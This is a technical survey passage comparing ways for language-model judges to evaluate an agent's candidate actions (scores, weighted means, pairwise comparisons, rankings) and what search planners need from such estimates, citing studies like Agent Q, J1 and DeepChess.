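In a separate test, training on the target numbers alone raised success from 30 to 34 percent. Adding the best action and the page it leads to gave 32 percent, and also adding the reason for that page's score gave 42 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the reasons behind the scores. A pointwise judge can evidently improve a lot without seeing rival candidates, though Mendes and Ritter did not train a judge that compares candidates on the same material.

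### Reading a score from the judge

When a judge answers "4", that number is only part of its output. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, including the other scores. A program can keep the most likely score and ignore the rest, or it can average all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the judge produces these probabilities for the two best clicks:

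| Score | Probability for A | Probability for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **Most likely score** | **4** | **4** |
| **Weighted mean** | **4.01** | **3.50** |

For A, the mean is

1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.13 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.01

The clicks have the same most likely score, but A has the higher mean because the judge gives it a higher chance of a 5. Koh and colleagues estimated such a mean less directly, by averaging sampled answers. With 20 samples per click, A would come out ahead about 95 times in 100. Reading the probabilities takes one call per click and has no sampling error. However, if the judge explains its reasoning first, the probabilities depend on that one explanation, whereas repeated samples cover several.

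Wang, Zhang and Choi's *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested both ways of reading a judge's answer on pairs of chat replies with known human preferences. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, which covered four models and both pointwise and pairwise judging. It also did better in the paper's listwise tests. The table gives percent accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, when the judge answered without giving an explanation. A tie counts as half right.

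| Judge | Format | Most likely answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Score each reply alone | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o | Score both replies together | 87.4 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o | Choose between the replies | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Score each reply alone | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Score both replies together | 75.2 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Choose between the replies | 58.9 | 68.6 |

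With Llama, scoring the replies together is three points better than scoring them alone if the program keeps only the most likely score, but 2.5 points worse if it takes the mean. An experiment that uses only the most likely score can therefore underrate scoring replies alone. The number of calls does not explain the difference, because the pairwise judge also made two calls per pair, one for each order. With GPT-4o, choosing between replies remained the most accurate method.

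Ties account for much of the mean's advantage. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17 percent of the pairs with a nine-point scale and on 20 percent with a 99-point scale, so a finer scale alone did not reduce ties. With both scales, the mean favored the right reply in more than 70 percent of the tied pairs. Having the judge explain itself first concentrated its scores, so the mean added less information beyond the most likely score. Leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of the 40 cases that used the mean of the judge's scores. The explanations were brief and the models date from 2024, so the result may not extend to models that reason at length.

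The mean also helps when a judge evaluates an agent's work. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge successful and failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Judges that gave a single whole-number score tied on 27 percent of comparisons. Averaging up to 20 possible scores, instead of using only the most likely one, raised the judge's accuracy at picking the successful run from 73.1 to 77.5 percent. But the prompt contains both runs and asks for a score for each, so the result supports using the mean but not judging each run alone.

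### Training on pairs and scoring alone

A judge trained on comparisons can also score one candidate at a time in use. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) split each of 22,000 preference pairs into two separate prompts. The judge reasoned about each response separately and gave it a score from 0 to 10. It received a reward of 1 if the preferred response scored higher and 0 otherwise. With this method, people don't need to assign exact scores, which are harder to collect than preferences.

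Whitehouse and colleagues trained pairwise judges on the same data, rewarding one version only if it chose correctly with the two answers in both orders. The table shows results on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of about 12,700 pairs of answers, mostly to mathematics, science and programming questions. "Consistent accuracy" is the percentage of pairs that a pairwise judge gets right in both orders, or in which a pointwise judge scores the better answer higher. The last column shows a pairwise judge's accuracy averaged over the two orders, or a pointwise judge's accuracy with half credit for ties.

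| Judge | Consistent accuracy | Ties or reversed verdicts | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, rewarded for consistency | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.3 |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.5 |
| 70B pairwise, trained on both orders | 61.2 | 21.9 | 72.6 |
| 70B pointwise | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 |

The first column favors the pointwise judge by design, because random guessing would score 25 percent for a pairwise judge and 50 percent for a pointwise judge that never gave ties. The two formats are almost equal in the last column. On the smaller JudgeBench, the same calculation puts the pointwise judge about three points ahead at 8B and the pairwise judge about two and a half points ahead at 70B. Scoring each answer alone made the judges more consistent but not clearly better at recognizing the right answer. Whitehouse and colleagues reduced ties further by averaging repeated scores.

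The reward depends only on which response scores higher, so, as with all preferences, it does not determine the overall level of the scores. This kind of training therefore does not guarantee that a threshold will detect when every action is bad.

In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to apply an explicit yes-or-no standard. One of their six criteria was whether an agent had called a tool with the right parameters. Labeled examples often differ in many ways at once, so a judge may learn the wrong distinction. If the good clicks in its training data all came from restaurant sites and the bad ones from airline sites, it might learn to recognize restaurant sites instead of good clicks.

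One model wrote a second response to the same request, intended to have the opposite label, so that the pair would isolate the relevant difference. Another model checked the pair in both orders, and the program kept the pair only if both verdicts matched the labels. The experimenters then trained Qwen3-8B on the original single responses and the new pairs. When used as a judge, the trained model received only one response.

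They measured performance by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives the "yes" and "no" labels equal weight. The averages over the six criteria were:

| Training | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Separate judges for single responses and pairs, then merged | 86.6 |
| Single responses only | 87.9 |
| Single responses and pairs together | 90.4 |

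Training on pairs alone barely helped, because knowing which of two responses meets a standard does not show where the standard lies. Adding pairs to training on single responses helped on all six criteria. The gain was 4.7 points for detecting invented information but only 1.1 for tool parameters, the criterion closest to judging an agent's action. On that criterion, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 92.0 without special training, and the small judge scored 89.9.

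The combined training set had nearly twice as many examples, and the pairs included responses that the judge trained only on single responses never saw. Zangooei and colleagues did not train a judge on those new responses one at a time, so the benefit may come from the extra contrasting responses rather than from comparing pairs. For factual correctness, some questions also appeared in both the training and test sets with different answers, so a new response written for training could reveal the answer to a test question. All the tests used single responses, so they don't show how accurate or consistent these judges would be relative to a judge that compares pairs when it is deployed.

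## The case for ranking all the actions together

Supporters of the listwise format, in which the judge ranks all the clicks together, expect it to combine the advantages of the other two formats. The judge can compare each click with every alternative and order the whole set in a single call. For example, a ranking of eight clicks shows which click the judge prefers in each of the 28 possible pairs.

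Ranking four candidate clicks together gives a verdict on each of the six pairs. As with scores, these verdicts never form a cycle, even if the judge is guessing. If the judge compares each pair separately, the six verdicts can come out in 64 ways, and only 24 of them fit a ranking.

A ranking could still be less accurate than separate comparisons, because the judge must consider more at once. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested this with descriptions of what a simulated moon lander did from a given moment onward, about seven for each moment. Two judges scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked the whole group, or compared two descriptions at a time. The table shows how often their verdicts on pairs matched the simulator's rewards, with a tie counting as half right.

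| Judge | Score each (%) | Rank the group (%) | Compare two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3 | 65.7 | 66.0 |

Ranking came within a point of direct comparison and took far fewer calls. About 560 rankings covered all 6,792 pairs in two orders, while direct comparison took about 1,650 calls for 823 pairs.

Scoring did worse largely because about half the pairs tied. When Flash-Lite gave two descriptions different scores, the scores ordered them correctly about 63 percent of the time, though these were probably the easier pairs. Yu did not use an average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities; doing so might have broken many of the ties. The judges also read what had already happened, so the test does not show how well a model can rank actions before anyone tries them.

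### Agent Q

Agent Q is the best-known system that ranks an agent's possible actions. At each web page, the model proposes K actions, and a judge ranks them by repeatedly picking the best of those that remain. This takes K − 1 calls, so Agent Q loses the advantage of a single call, but the judge answers a simpler question each time.

The program then explores the actions with Monte Carlo tree search and records which attempts succeed. This gives each action an average outcome, Q̃. The ranking gives it a second value, Q̂, and the program combines them:

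Q(s, a) = α Q̃(s, a) + (1 − α) Q̂(s, a)

The weight α sets how much the search outcomes count. Outcomes are direct evidence of success, but a search can try each action only a few times, and a failure at the end does not show which step caused it. The ranking gives the program information about each step, but it helps only if its order reflects the actions' values. Putta and colleagues assume it does when they attribute the order to an implicit value function.

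When the combined values of two actions differ by more than a threshold, the program stores them as a preference pair. It then trains the agent on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred actions more likely and rejected ones less likely.

Putta and colleagues support this step with a theorem. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the Q values as the hidden values. Training on such preferences then leads to the policy

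π*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / β)

Here π₀ is the policy before training, and β controls how far the new policy may move from it. DPO treats β log(π/π₀) as an action's hidden value in a Bradley-Terry model. If Q produced the preferences, the fitted hidden values must equal Q up to a constant, and solving for π gives the formula. The resulting policy is optimal in that it best balances high action values against staying close to π₀.

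If β were 0.1 and the agent used the true action values, it would choose A 59 percent of the time instead of 30. It would choose B 40 percent of the time instead of 45, and the combined share for C and D would fall to about 1 percent. The average chance of a correct booking would rise from 0.564 to 0.66.

However, the training procedure does not meet the theorem's assumption. The values of clicks A and C differ by 0.35, so the theorem requires preferences that favor A only 59 percent of the time. A threshold instead produces a pair that always favors A. It treats A and D the same way, even though their values differ by more. The theorem also takes the Q values as given, so it provides no evidence that a model's ranking recovers them.

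Putta and colleagues tested the method on OpenTable, a restaurant booking site, with an agent based on Llama 3 70B:

| Agent | Bookings completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 18.6 |
| DPO on final outcomes only | 71.8 |
| Agent Q without the judge's rankings | 75.2 |
| Agent Q | 81.7 |
| Agent Q, also searching during the test | 95.4 |

Agent Q scored 9.9 points higher than a model trained on final outcomes, and the judge's rankings account for 6.5 of those points. But the experiment behind the 6.5-point figure removed the judge's feedback instead of replacing the rankings with separate scores, so it doesn't show whether scoring would have helped as much.

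On WebShop, the simulated shop, Agent Q beat outcome-only DPO by 0.9 points. Putta and colleagues report that DPO baseline as 37.5 percent in a chart and 40.6 percent in the text, a difference larger than the gain.

### What equal steps lose

To average a ranking with search outcomes, a program has to turn ranks into numbers. Putta and colleagues give no formula for this in the main text. The simplest method is to space the ranks equally. Yu derives a formula of this kind for training an agent from comparisons alone. If n candidates are in the group and one of them beats ρ others, its value is

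(2ρ − (n − 1)) / (n − 1)

The four clicks get rank values of 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. Rescaling these values to the range of the true chances gives 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. The order is correct and the values of A and D are exact, but B is too low by 0.12 and C by 0.05. The last column below is the average of the rank values and exact search outcomes, with α set to one half.

| Pair | True gap | Gap from ranks | Gap after averaging |
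|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| B over C | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.235 |
| C over D | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| A over C | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| B over D | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| A over D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Suppose the program keeps pairs whose values differ by more than 0.15. With true values, it would drop only the pair A over B. With rank values, it keeps that pair too. Raising the threshold to 0.22 removes A over B but also wrongly removes B over C and C over D. No threshold can fix this, because all neighbors in the ranking are the same distance apart.

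Keeping the preference for A over B does little harm if the judge has the order right. But a judge is most likely to misorder close pairs, and swapping A and B would create an equally strong preference for the worse click.

Averaging with exact outcomes fixes the problem in this example, since any threshold between 0.14 and 0.22 excludes only the preference for A over B. Real searches are much noisier. If the program tries each click once, there is a 19 percent chance that A fails and B succeeds. Averaging their outcome values of 0 and 1 with the ranks then gives A 0.35 and B 0.75, so the program stores a preference for B even though the judge ranked the clicks correctly.

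Equal steps also hide how much a decision matters. If all four clicks had chances between 0.60 and 0.63, converting their ranking this way would still spread them from 0.10 to 0.70.

Yu's training experiment shows how this can hurt an agent. The lander had to come down on the left half of its pad, which the simulator's usual reward doesn't require. Every 20 steps, Flash-Lite ranked descriptions of the attempts still in progress, and the program trained the lander on the resulting order. In five training runs, 99 percent of the attempts that ended without a crash ended on the left. But only 27 percent of all attempts ended in a landing, compared with 92 percent when the simulator supplied correct comparisons.

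Yu attributes the difference to the judge's errors on similar failures. Early in training, almost every attempt crashed, and when two crashes had nearly equal rewards, the judge ordered them correctly only 53 percent of the time. With equal steps between neighboring ranks, the order of two similar crashes counted as much as a useful distinction.

Ranking outcomes can even favor the wrong action when some outcomes are very bad. In Yu's example, one action always yields a reward of 0, while a riskier one yields 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The risky action wins 90 percent of comparisons, but its average reward is −1.1. This cannot happen on the booking page, where every attempt either succeeds or fails, but it could if one of the clicks sometimes cost the user a large deposit. A judge would avoid the mistake if it ranked actions by expected outcome rather than by what usually happens.

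### Votes and the Plackett-Luce model

A program that needs only the best action can ask the model for a vote instead of a full ranking. Yao and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts on a writing task in which GPT-4 had to write four paragraphs ending in four given sentences. GPT-4 drafted five plans, and the program showed it all five and asked it to analyze them and "conclude which is most promising". The program asked this five times and kept the plan with the most votes. It chose among five finished passages in the same way.

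In 100 comparisons, people preferred the resulting passages 41 times, preferred those from a single plan 21 times, and rated the two as similar 38 times. Yao and colleagues did not compare voting with scoring each draft, so the gain could come from having five drafts to choose from. GPT-4 rated passages produced by repeatedly revising one draft as slightly more coherent than those produced by voting, at 7.67 out of 10 against 7.56.

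Each vote gives the winning action a value of 1 and every other action 0, so a single vote doesn't show how the losing actions rank. Repeated votes provide more information, because how often each action wins indicates how strongly the judge favors it.

The Plackett-Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce, extends this idea to full rankings. It assumes that a judge fills the list from the top, choosing each time among the items that remain. The chance of choosing an item is proportional to exp(h), where h is its hidden value. For the order A, B, C, D, this gives

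P = e^h(A) / (e^h(A) + e^h(B) + e^h(C) + e^h(D)) × e^h(B) / (e^h(B) + e^h(C) + e^h(D)) × e^h(C) / (e^h(C) + e^h(D))

With only two items, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. The formula also describes the same steps as Agent Q's repeated removal, although Putta and colleagues use the ranks without fitting such a model.

If the hidden values are again the log-odds of success, the three factors are 0.51, 0.72 and 0.83, so the judge produces the correct order 30 percent of the time. It puts A first 51 percent of the time and B first 35 percent, and an agent that follows its top choice has an average success rate of 0.62. A pairwise knockout with the same hidden values reaches 0.63 but needs three calls instead of one.

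A single ranking doesn't show how far apart the actions are, but many rankings together do, as repeated pairwise verdicts do. For example, A comes first 1.43 times as often as B, and the logarithm of that ratio, 0.358, is the difference between their log-odds.

Five votes would be too few for this, because with the same judge there is a 47 percent chance that neither C nor D gets a vote, which would leave the program unable to tell them apart. The calculation also assumes that the ratio between A and B stays the same whatever else is on the list, but adding or removing options can change a real judge's preferences.

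### Scoring with the rivals in view

Another way to keep the gaps is to show the judge all the candidates and ask for a number for each. Tang, Chen and Lan (2026) used this method in *Agent Alpha*, an agent that operates a desktop computer. Like Singh and colleagues, they argue that separate scores lack a common frame of reference. Their program tries up to five actions from each screen. The judge sees all the actions and the screens they led to, and gives each action a value between −1 and 1.

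Tang and colleagues also ran a version in which the judge scored each action separately. On OSWorld, a benchmark of about 360 computer tasks, the agent completed 64.3 percent with joint scoring and 58.0 percent with separate scoring, a difference of about 23 tasks. Both versions used GPT-5-mini and the same search settings.

Of these systems, Agent Alpha comes closest to the test missing from Agent Q. Its results support showing the judge the alternatives together, but the judge gave numbers in both versions, so the results are not evidence that ranks are better than scores. The judge also saw what each action had done, which a judge choosing before any action is taken would have to predict.

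How the search used the values mattered more than how the judge produced them. Agent Alpha normally gives an action the highest value found anywhere after it in the search. Replacing this maximum with an average lowered the success rate to 45.4 percent, a drop three times as large as the one caused by scoring actions separately.

A prompt that presents all the candidates together can ask for ranks as well as scores. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge chat replies. The model receives all the replies along with a principle, such as a preference for clear language. It explains its reasoning, scores each reply from 1 to 5 and ranks the replies from best to worst.

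Yu and colleagues train their judge with a reward that reflects the gaps between scores, which equal steps leave out. If the correct scores are 5, 2 and 1, the judge loses more reward for swapping the first two replies than for swapping the last two. It also earns partial credit for scores close to the correct ones, and for a ranking that agrees with its own scores. When Yu and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, the judge's accuracy on their benchmark fell from 81.9 to 78.2 percent.

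Training on pairs instead of whole lists lowered accuracy further, to 73.2 percent, barely above the untrained model's 71.3 percent. However, the benchmark may favor list training. It consists of lists, and Yu and colleagues derived the correct answers from four other models' scores and rankings of each list, then had people check the results. The experiment is therefore better evidence that list training teaches a judge to reproduce such rankings than that the judge's scores match real outcomes.

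A judge can also score one candidate with rivals present only for comparison. In *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs*, Jakhar, Dumontier and Celebi (2026) searched databases of biological relationships for chains of links that explain how a drug treats a disease. When the search reaches a new partial chain, the program selects promising rivals of similar length and shows them to the judge with the new chain. It then averages the new chain's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The search can store the result, but it may depend on which rivals the program selected. Jakhar and colleagues did not test whether showing the rivals improved the scores.

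### Longer prompts and longer lists

Ranking all the actions together can use far fewer input tokens. Suppose the request, history and current page take 5,000 tokens and each proposed click takes 50. One listwise prompt for four clicks takes 5,200 tokens. Scoring each click separately takes 20,200, because the program sends the request, history and page four times, and comparing every pair takes 30,600. Agent Q's repeated removal would take 15,450.

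The listwise prompt grows quickly if each click comes with the page it leads to, as in Agent Alpha. With 5,000 tokens for each resulting page, the prompt is 25,200 tokens long. Scoring the actions separately takes 40,200 tokens in total, but each prompt is only 10,050. The listwise judge therefore has to find the relevant differences in a text two and a half times as long.

A full ranking also becomes harder to get right as the list grows. Four clicks have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320. If a judge has an 80 percent chance of filling each place correctly, it gets the full order right 51 percent of the time for four clicks but only 21 percent for eight. Mistakes lower in the order affect a training program that uses every pair, but not an agent that needs only the best click.

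Some agents may rarely need long lists of actions. Tang and colleagues found little benefit from trying more than five actions per screen, and their explanation is that the best action is usually among the model's top five proposals.

Jakhar and colleagues often had more links to choose from than a judge model could rank reliably in one prompt. Their program divides the links into small batches and puts the same few links, called pivots, in every batch. The judge ranks and scores each batch. The program then averages each pivot's results across batches and places the other links between the pivots. It discards the lowest links and repeats the process until one batch remains. Finally, it combines each link's rank with its score, so the final values can reflect how much the links differ in quality as well as their order.

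With eight clicks and batches of four, the first round could use two pivots and three batches, and a final batch would then order the best four clicks. That makes four calls, half as many as scoring each click once. The three first-round batches can run at once, so the program waits for only two rounds of answers. Agent Q's repeated removal would need seven calls for the same eight clicks, run one after another.

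## What a planner needs from the estimates

A ranking is enough for an agent that immediately clicks the top choice and never reconsiders it, but a planner, a program that compares several courses of action before committing to one, usually needs more information than the order of the actions.

### Order, gaps and level

An ordinal scale gives only the order of the actions. An interval scale also gives the gaps between them, as the Celsius scale does for temperatures, but its zero point is arbitrary. On an absolute scale, each value also has a fixed meaning, so 0.70 means seven successes in ten attempts.

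| What the program does | What the estimates must get right |
|---|---|
| Picks one click now | The order of the clicks on this page |
| Keeps the best few partial plans (beam search) | The order of actions across different pages |
| Averages values over a search tree | The gaps, on one scale for the whole tree |
| Weighs a gain against a cost or risk | The gaps, in units of success |
| Stops, gives up or asks the user | The level |

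Beam search tries actions from several pages and keeps the most promising results across all of them. Best-first search, which Koh and colleagues used on web pages, always continues from the highest-scoring node anywhere in the tree. Both methods need estimates that rank candidates from different pages in a single order, but they don't need exact differences in score.

A planner that averages over possible outcomes also needs to know how far apart their values are. Suppose a risky click leads half the time to a page worth 0.9 and half the time to one worth 0.1, for an average of 0.5. A safe click always leads to a third page. The safe click is better if that page is worth 0.6, but the risky click is better if it is worth 0.4. The three pages rank in the same order in both cases, so their ranking can't determine which click is better.

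Monte Carlo tree search usually works with such averages. It also adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, so doubling all the gaps between estimates makes it explore less even though the order stays the same. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists averages or sums as the typical way to pass values back up the tree in mathematics, and the maximum as typical for writing code, where one program that passes its tests is enough. Finding the maximum requires only an order, as long as that order covers the whole tree.

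When actions differ in cost, a planner needs to know how much better one is than another, even for a single decision. If click A had a 0.08 higher probability of securing the booking than click B but required a non-refundable fee that B did not, A would be worth choosing only if the user valued the booking at more than 12.5 times the fee. To decide whether to stop, the planner needs an estimate of the actual probability of success, because the alternative, such as phoning the restaurant, is outside the search tree. To decide whether to go back to an earlier page, it needs at least a comparison between that page and the current one.

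### The constant that comparisons cannot reveal

Comparisons within one state contain no information about the level. Let c(s) be any number that depends only on the state, and add it to every action value there:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c(s)

For any two actions a and b in that state,

Q′(s, a) − Q′(s, b) = Q(s, a) + c(s) − Q(s, b) − c(s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Adding the same constant to every value in Q gives a new set of values, Q′, with the same order and the same differences. Any preference probability that depends only on those differences is also unchanged, so judges with values Q and Q′ would give each verdict with the same probability, however often the program asked. If preferences depend instead on differences in the log-odds of success, the same proof applies to a constant added to the log-odds.

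Now suppose a search has reached two pages with two possible clicks each. One page is promising and the other nearly hopeless.

| Page | Click | True value | Value from rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | Best | 0.9 | 1 |
| Promising | Other | 0.8 | −1 |
| Nearly hopeless | Best | 0.3 | 1 |
| Nearly hopeless | Other | 0.1 | −1 |

Ranking gives both best clicks the same value, so a beam search that keeps two clicks would keep those worth 0.9 and 0.3 and discard the one worth 0.8. If it kept only one and broke the tie at random, the expected value would be 0.6 instead of 0.9. A perfect judge would not help, because every ranking in the table is already correct.

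### Games searched by comparison

Game programs have used comparisons successfully for decades. In 1989 Gerald Tesauro published a method for backgammon called comparison training, in which a neural network received two positions that a player could move to and learned which one an expert preferred. Tesauro could build the network from two identical halves, each scoring one position, which ruled out cyclic preferences. These scores were enough to choose a move. But the expert's choices only compared moves available on the same turn, so they did not make scores comparable across turns, as a search that averaged over future dice rolls would need.

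*DeepChess* (David, Netanyahu and Wolf, 2017) bases a full chess search on comparisons between positions. Its network learned to predict which of two positions came from a game that White won and which from a game that Black won. The two positions came from different games, so the network learned to compare positions anywhere in a search tree. It was right on 98 percent of pairs it had not trained on, although the positions in those pairs probably differ more than the positions reached by two alternative moves.

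Chess programs commonly use alpha-beta search, which assumes each side picks its best move and skips lines the opponent would never allow. An ordinary program stores the score of the best option found so far for each side. DeepChess instead stores the positions themselves and compares each new position with them. The order of the positions is enough for alpha-beta search because it only takes maximums and minimums.

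David and colleagues replaced the hand-tuned scoring function in Falcon, a grandmaster-level program, with their network. The new version evaluated positions four times more slowly but beat the original 51.5 to 48.5 over 100 games. With four times as much thinking time, it won 63.5 to 36.5. Comparisons can therefore support a strong search, but the method does not produce absolute values, so it cannot average over the random results of an action or estimate the chance of winning. An agent using this method would also have to compare pages from different branches, and a ranking of the clicks on one page does not provide those comparisons.

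*Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2018) adapts a search that normally averages numerical scores so that it needs only comparisons. At each position, the program chooses two actions, plays each one forward, records which gave the better result, and passes that result back to the previous position. Because it plays two actions at every position, the number of trial runs grows exponentially with the length of the path. A path of ten positions can take 512 trial runs instead of one. The growth slows once the comparisons clearly favor one action, because the program can then choose that action twice and play it only once.

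The test was the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The comparison-based program and an ordinary Monte Carlo search used the same estimate of the distance to the solution, but the comparison-based program learned only which of two estimates was better. The ordinary search did somewhat better with up to about 1,000 simulated moves per turn. With larger budgets and the best settings, the comparison-based program usually did slightly better. Knowing the order of the estimates was therefore nearly enough in this puzzle, where moves have no random effects. The extra trial runs would be a much greater burden on a live website, because the program would have to reset the site for each one.

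*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) removed the need for paired runs. Its program stores the results of earlier runs and uses them to estimate how often each action's result would beat another's. An action's value is its Borda score, which is its average chance of beating the other actions at that position. Suppose one action has produced results of 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and another 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The first has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3, but the second wins two-thirds of the comparisons, so the program gives it the higher value.

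On seven video games with four computing budgets each, this method had an average rank of 1.9 among six programs, against 3.1 for ordinary Monte Carlo search. Joppen and Fürnkranz attribute the advantage to the games' artificial reward numbers. A large penalty for dying can make ordinary search so cautious that it stands still instead of jumping a gap. The sizes of the differences between scores help a planner only if they are roughly right, and ignoring them can be better than trusting arbitrary ones. The drawback of ignoring them is that the program may choose an action that usually wins but occasionally ends in disaster.

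Borda scores also do not carry over from one position to another. When every run ends in success or failure and ties count as half a win, an action with chance p beats one with chance q with probability

p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q)

On the promising page, the best click is worth 0.9 but gets a Borda score of 0.55, because it is worth only 0.1 more than the alternative. On the nearly hopeless page, the best click is worth 0.3 but gets 0.60. A program that compared these scores across pages would choose the worse click. Joppen and Fürnkranz warn against such comparisons, and their search uses the scores only to choose among actions at the same position.

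### LLaMA-Berry's global ranking

*LLaMA-Berry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by making each node in the search tree a complete solution to the same mathematics problem, so any two nodes can be compared directly, wherever they are in the tree. An action is a rewrite of a solution after the model has criticized it.

A small model trained on pairs of solutions answers whether the first is better than the second. The program counts a probability of at least one half as a win and then assumes that the preferences are transitive. If solution 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 3, it adds a win for 1 over 3. It ranks the solutions by their number of wins and gives each one a score between 0 and 1:

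global score = 1 − (rank − 1) / (number of solutions − 1)

The program uses the pairwise probabilities to break ties. A solution's final value combines its global score with the share of comparisons it wins against its rewrites. The search then updates the original solution's value with the value of each new rewrite.

Adding the implied wins can magnify an error. Suppose the method ranked the four booking clicks and got every verdict right except one, D over A. Then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, so the program would infer that every click beats every other and give them all the same count. Counting only the original wins would still put A and B ahead of C and D.

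With Llama-3.1-8B as the solver and a budget of eight, LLaMA-Berry solved 47.2 percent of the competition problems in OlympiadBench. A majority vote among eight answers from the same model solved 24.8 percent. The gain combines the effects of rewriting, search and the pairwise model, so it does not measure the benefit of comparison alone.

The global score also doesn't measure how much better one solution is than another, or how good any of them is in absolute terms. The best solution always scores 1, even if every solution is wrong, and the scores of old solutions can change whenever the search adds a new one. These limits matter little when the aim is to find the best answer to one problem within a fixed budget. But the score would be a poor guide for deciding when to stop, or which of two problems needs more work.

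### Ways to restore the level

A planner can sometimes recover what comparisons within a page leave out. One way is to use an action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the action's value minus the value of the state. The constant c(s) cancels out of this difference. On the booking page, A has an advantage of 0.136, B 0.056, C −0.214 and D −0.464. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument by Setlur and colleagues that process reward models, which evaluate intermediate steps, should measure advantage instead of only checking whether a step is correct.

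If each click leads to one definite page and the only reward comes at the end, the value of the next page is

V(next) = Q(s, a) = V(s) + advantage of a

Adding up the advantages along each path puts every page in the tree on the same scale. The value of the starting page remains unknown, but all the paths share it, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The calculation requires the agent's probability of choosing each action and accurate gaps between the actions' values in units of success, which ranks do not provide. Errors also accumulate. If each advantage has an independent error of about 0.05, the total after ten steps has an error of about 0.16.

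Another way is to have the judge compare each new page with a saved page whose success rate has been measured, such as one from which the agent has succeeded in 50 of 100 runs. Comparisons with several saved pages that have different success rates would give a range for the new page's rate. The program could also score one click on each page and use comparisons to place the other clicks around it, but any error in that score would shift the estimates for every click on the page. Both methods require the judge to evaluate clicks or pages by the same standard across states, which is what a pointwise judge is supposed to do.

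### When comparing beats scoring

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, determined which format gives more accurate values for the same effort under a simple statistical model. In this model, a score equals the candidate's hidden value plus random noise with standard deviation σ_score. A comparison takes the difference between two candidates' hidden values, adds noise with standard deviation σ_comp, and picks the first candidate if the result is positive and the second if it is negative. This comparison rule is the Thurstone model, which resembles the Bradley-Terry model but uses the normal distribution.

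Suppose the judge makes n judgments in total, spread evenly over d candidates or over all their pairs. In the worst case, the best possible estimate from scores has an average squared error per candidate of

σ_score² × d / n

For comparisons, the error lies between two constant multiples of σ_comp² × d / n, so it falls at the same rate as the error for scores, even though each comparison gives only one bit. Which format is better depends on the two noise levels and the range of the hidden values but, given enough judgments, not on the number of judgments or candidates.

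The constants are too loose to settle most practical cases. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the analysis, gives explicit bounds. If hidden values lie between −1 and 1 and σ_comp is 1, σ_score must exceed about 100 before those bounds guarantee that comparing is better, and must be below about 0.004 before they guarantee that scoring is better.

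When two clicks have nearly equal values, n comparisons estimate the gap between them with a variance of about (π/2)σ_comp² / n, while n scores divided equally between the clicks give 4σ_score² / n. Comparing is therefore better if σ_comp is less than about 1.6 times σ_score. If a judge compares by silently scoring both clicks, with independent noise each time, the ratio is 1.4, so comparing is still slightly better, but only because each comparison call contains two hidden scores. If the two methods are given the same number of clicks to read instead of the same number of calls, the threshold falls to 1.13, and scoring is better for the same judge.

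Shah and colleagues measured the noise in human judgments on seven tasks, with 100 paid online workers for each. They assigned each worker at random either to compare items or to give numbers. Comparing directly put fewer pairs in the wrong order on six of the seven tasks and took less time on all seven. For three tasks, the experimenters also combined the answers of five workers to estimate the true values:

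| Task | Pairs in wrong order, comparing / scoring (%) | Squared error, comparing / scoring | Rank correlation, comparing / scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40 / 42 | 0.358 / 0.350 | 0.277 / 0.129 |
| Distances between cities | 17 / 20 | 0.168 / 0.330 | 0.547 / 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20 / 29 | 0.444 / 0.508 | 0.513 / 0.304 |

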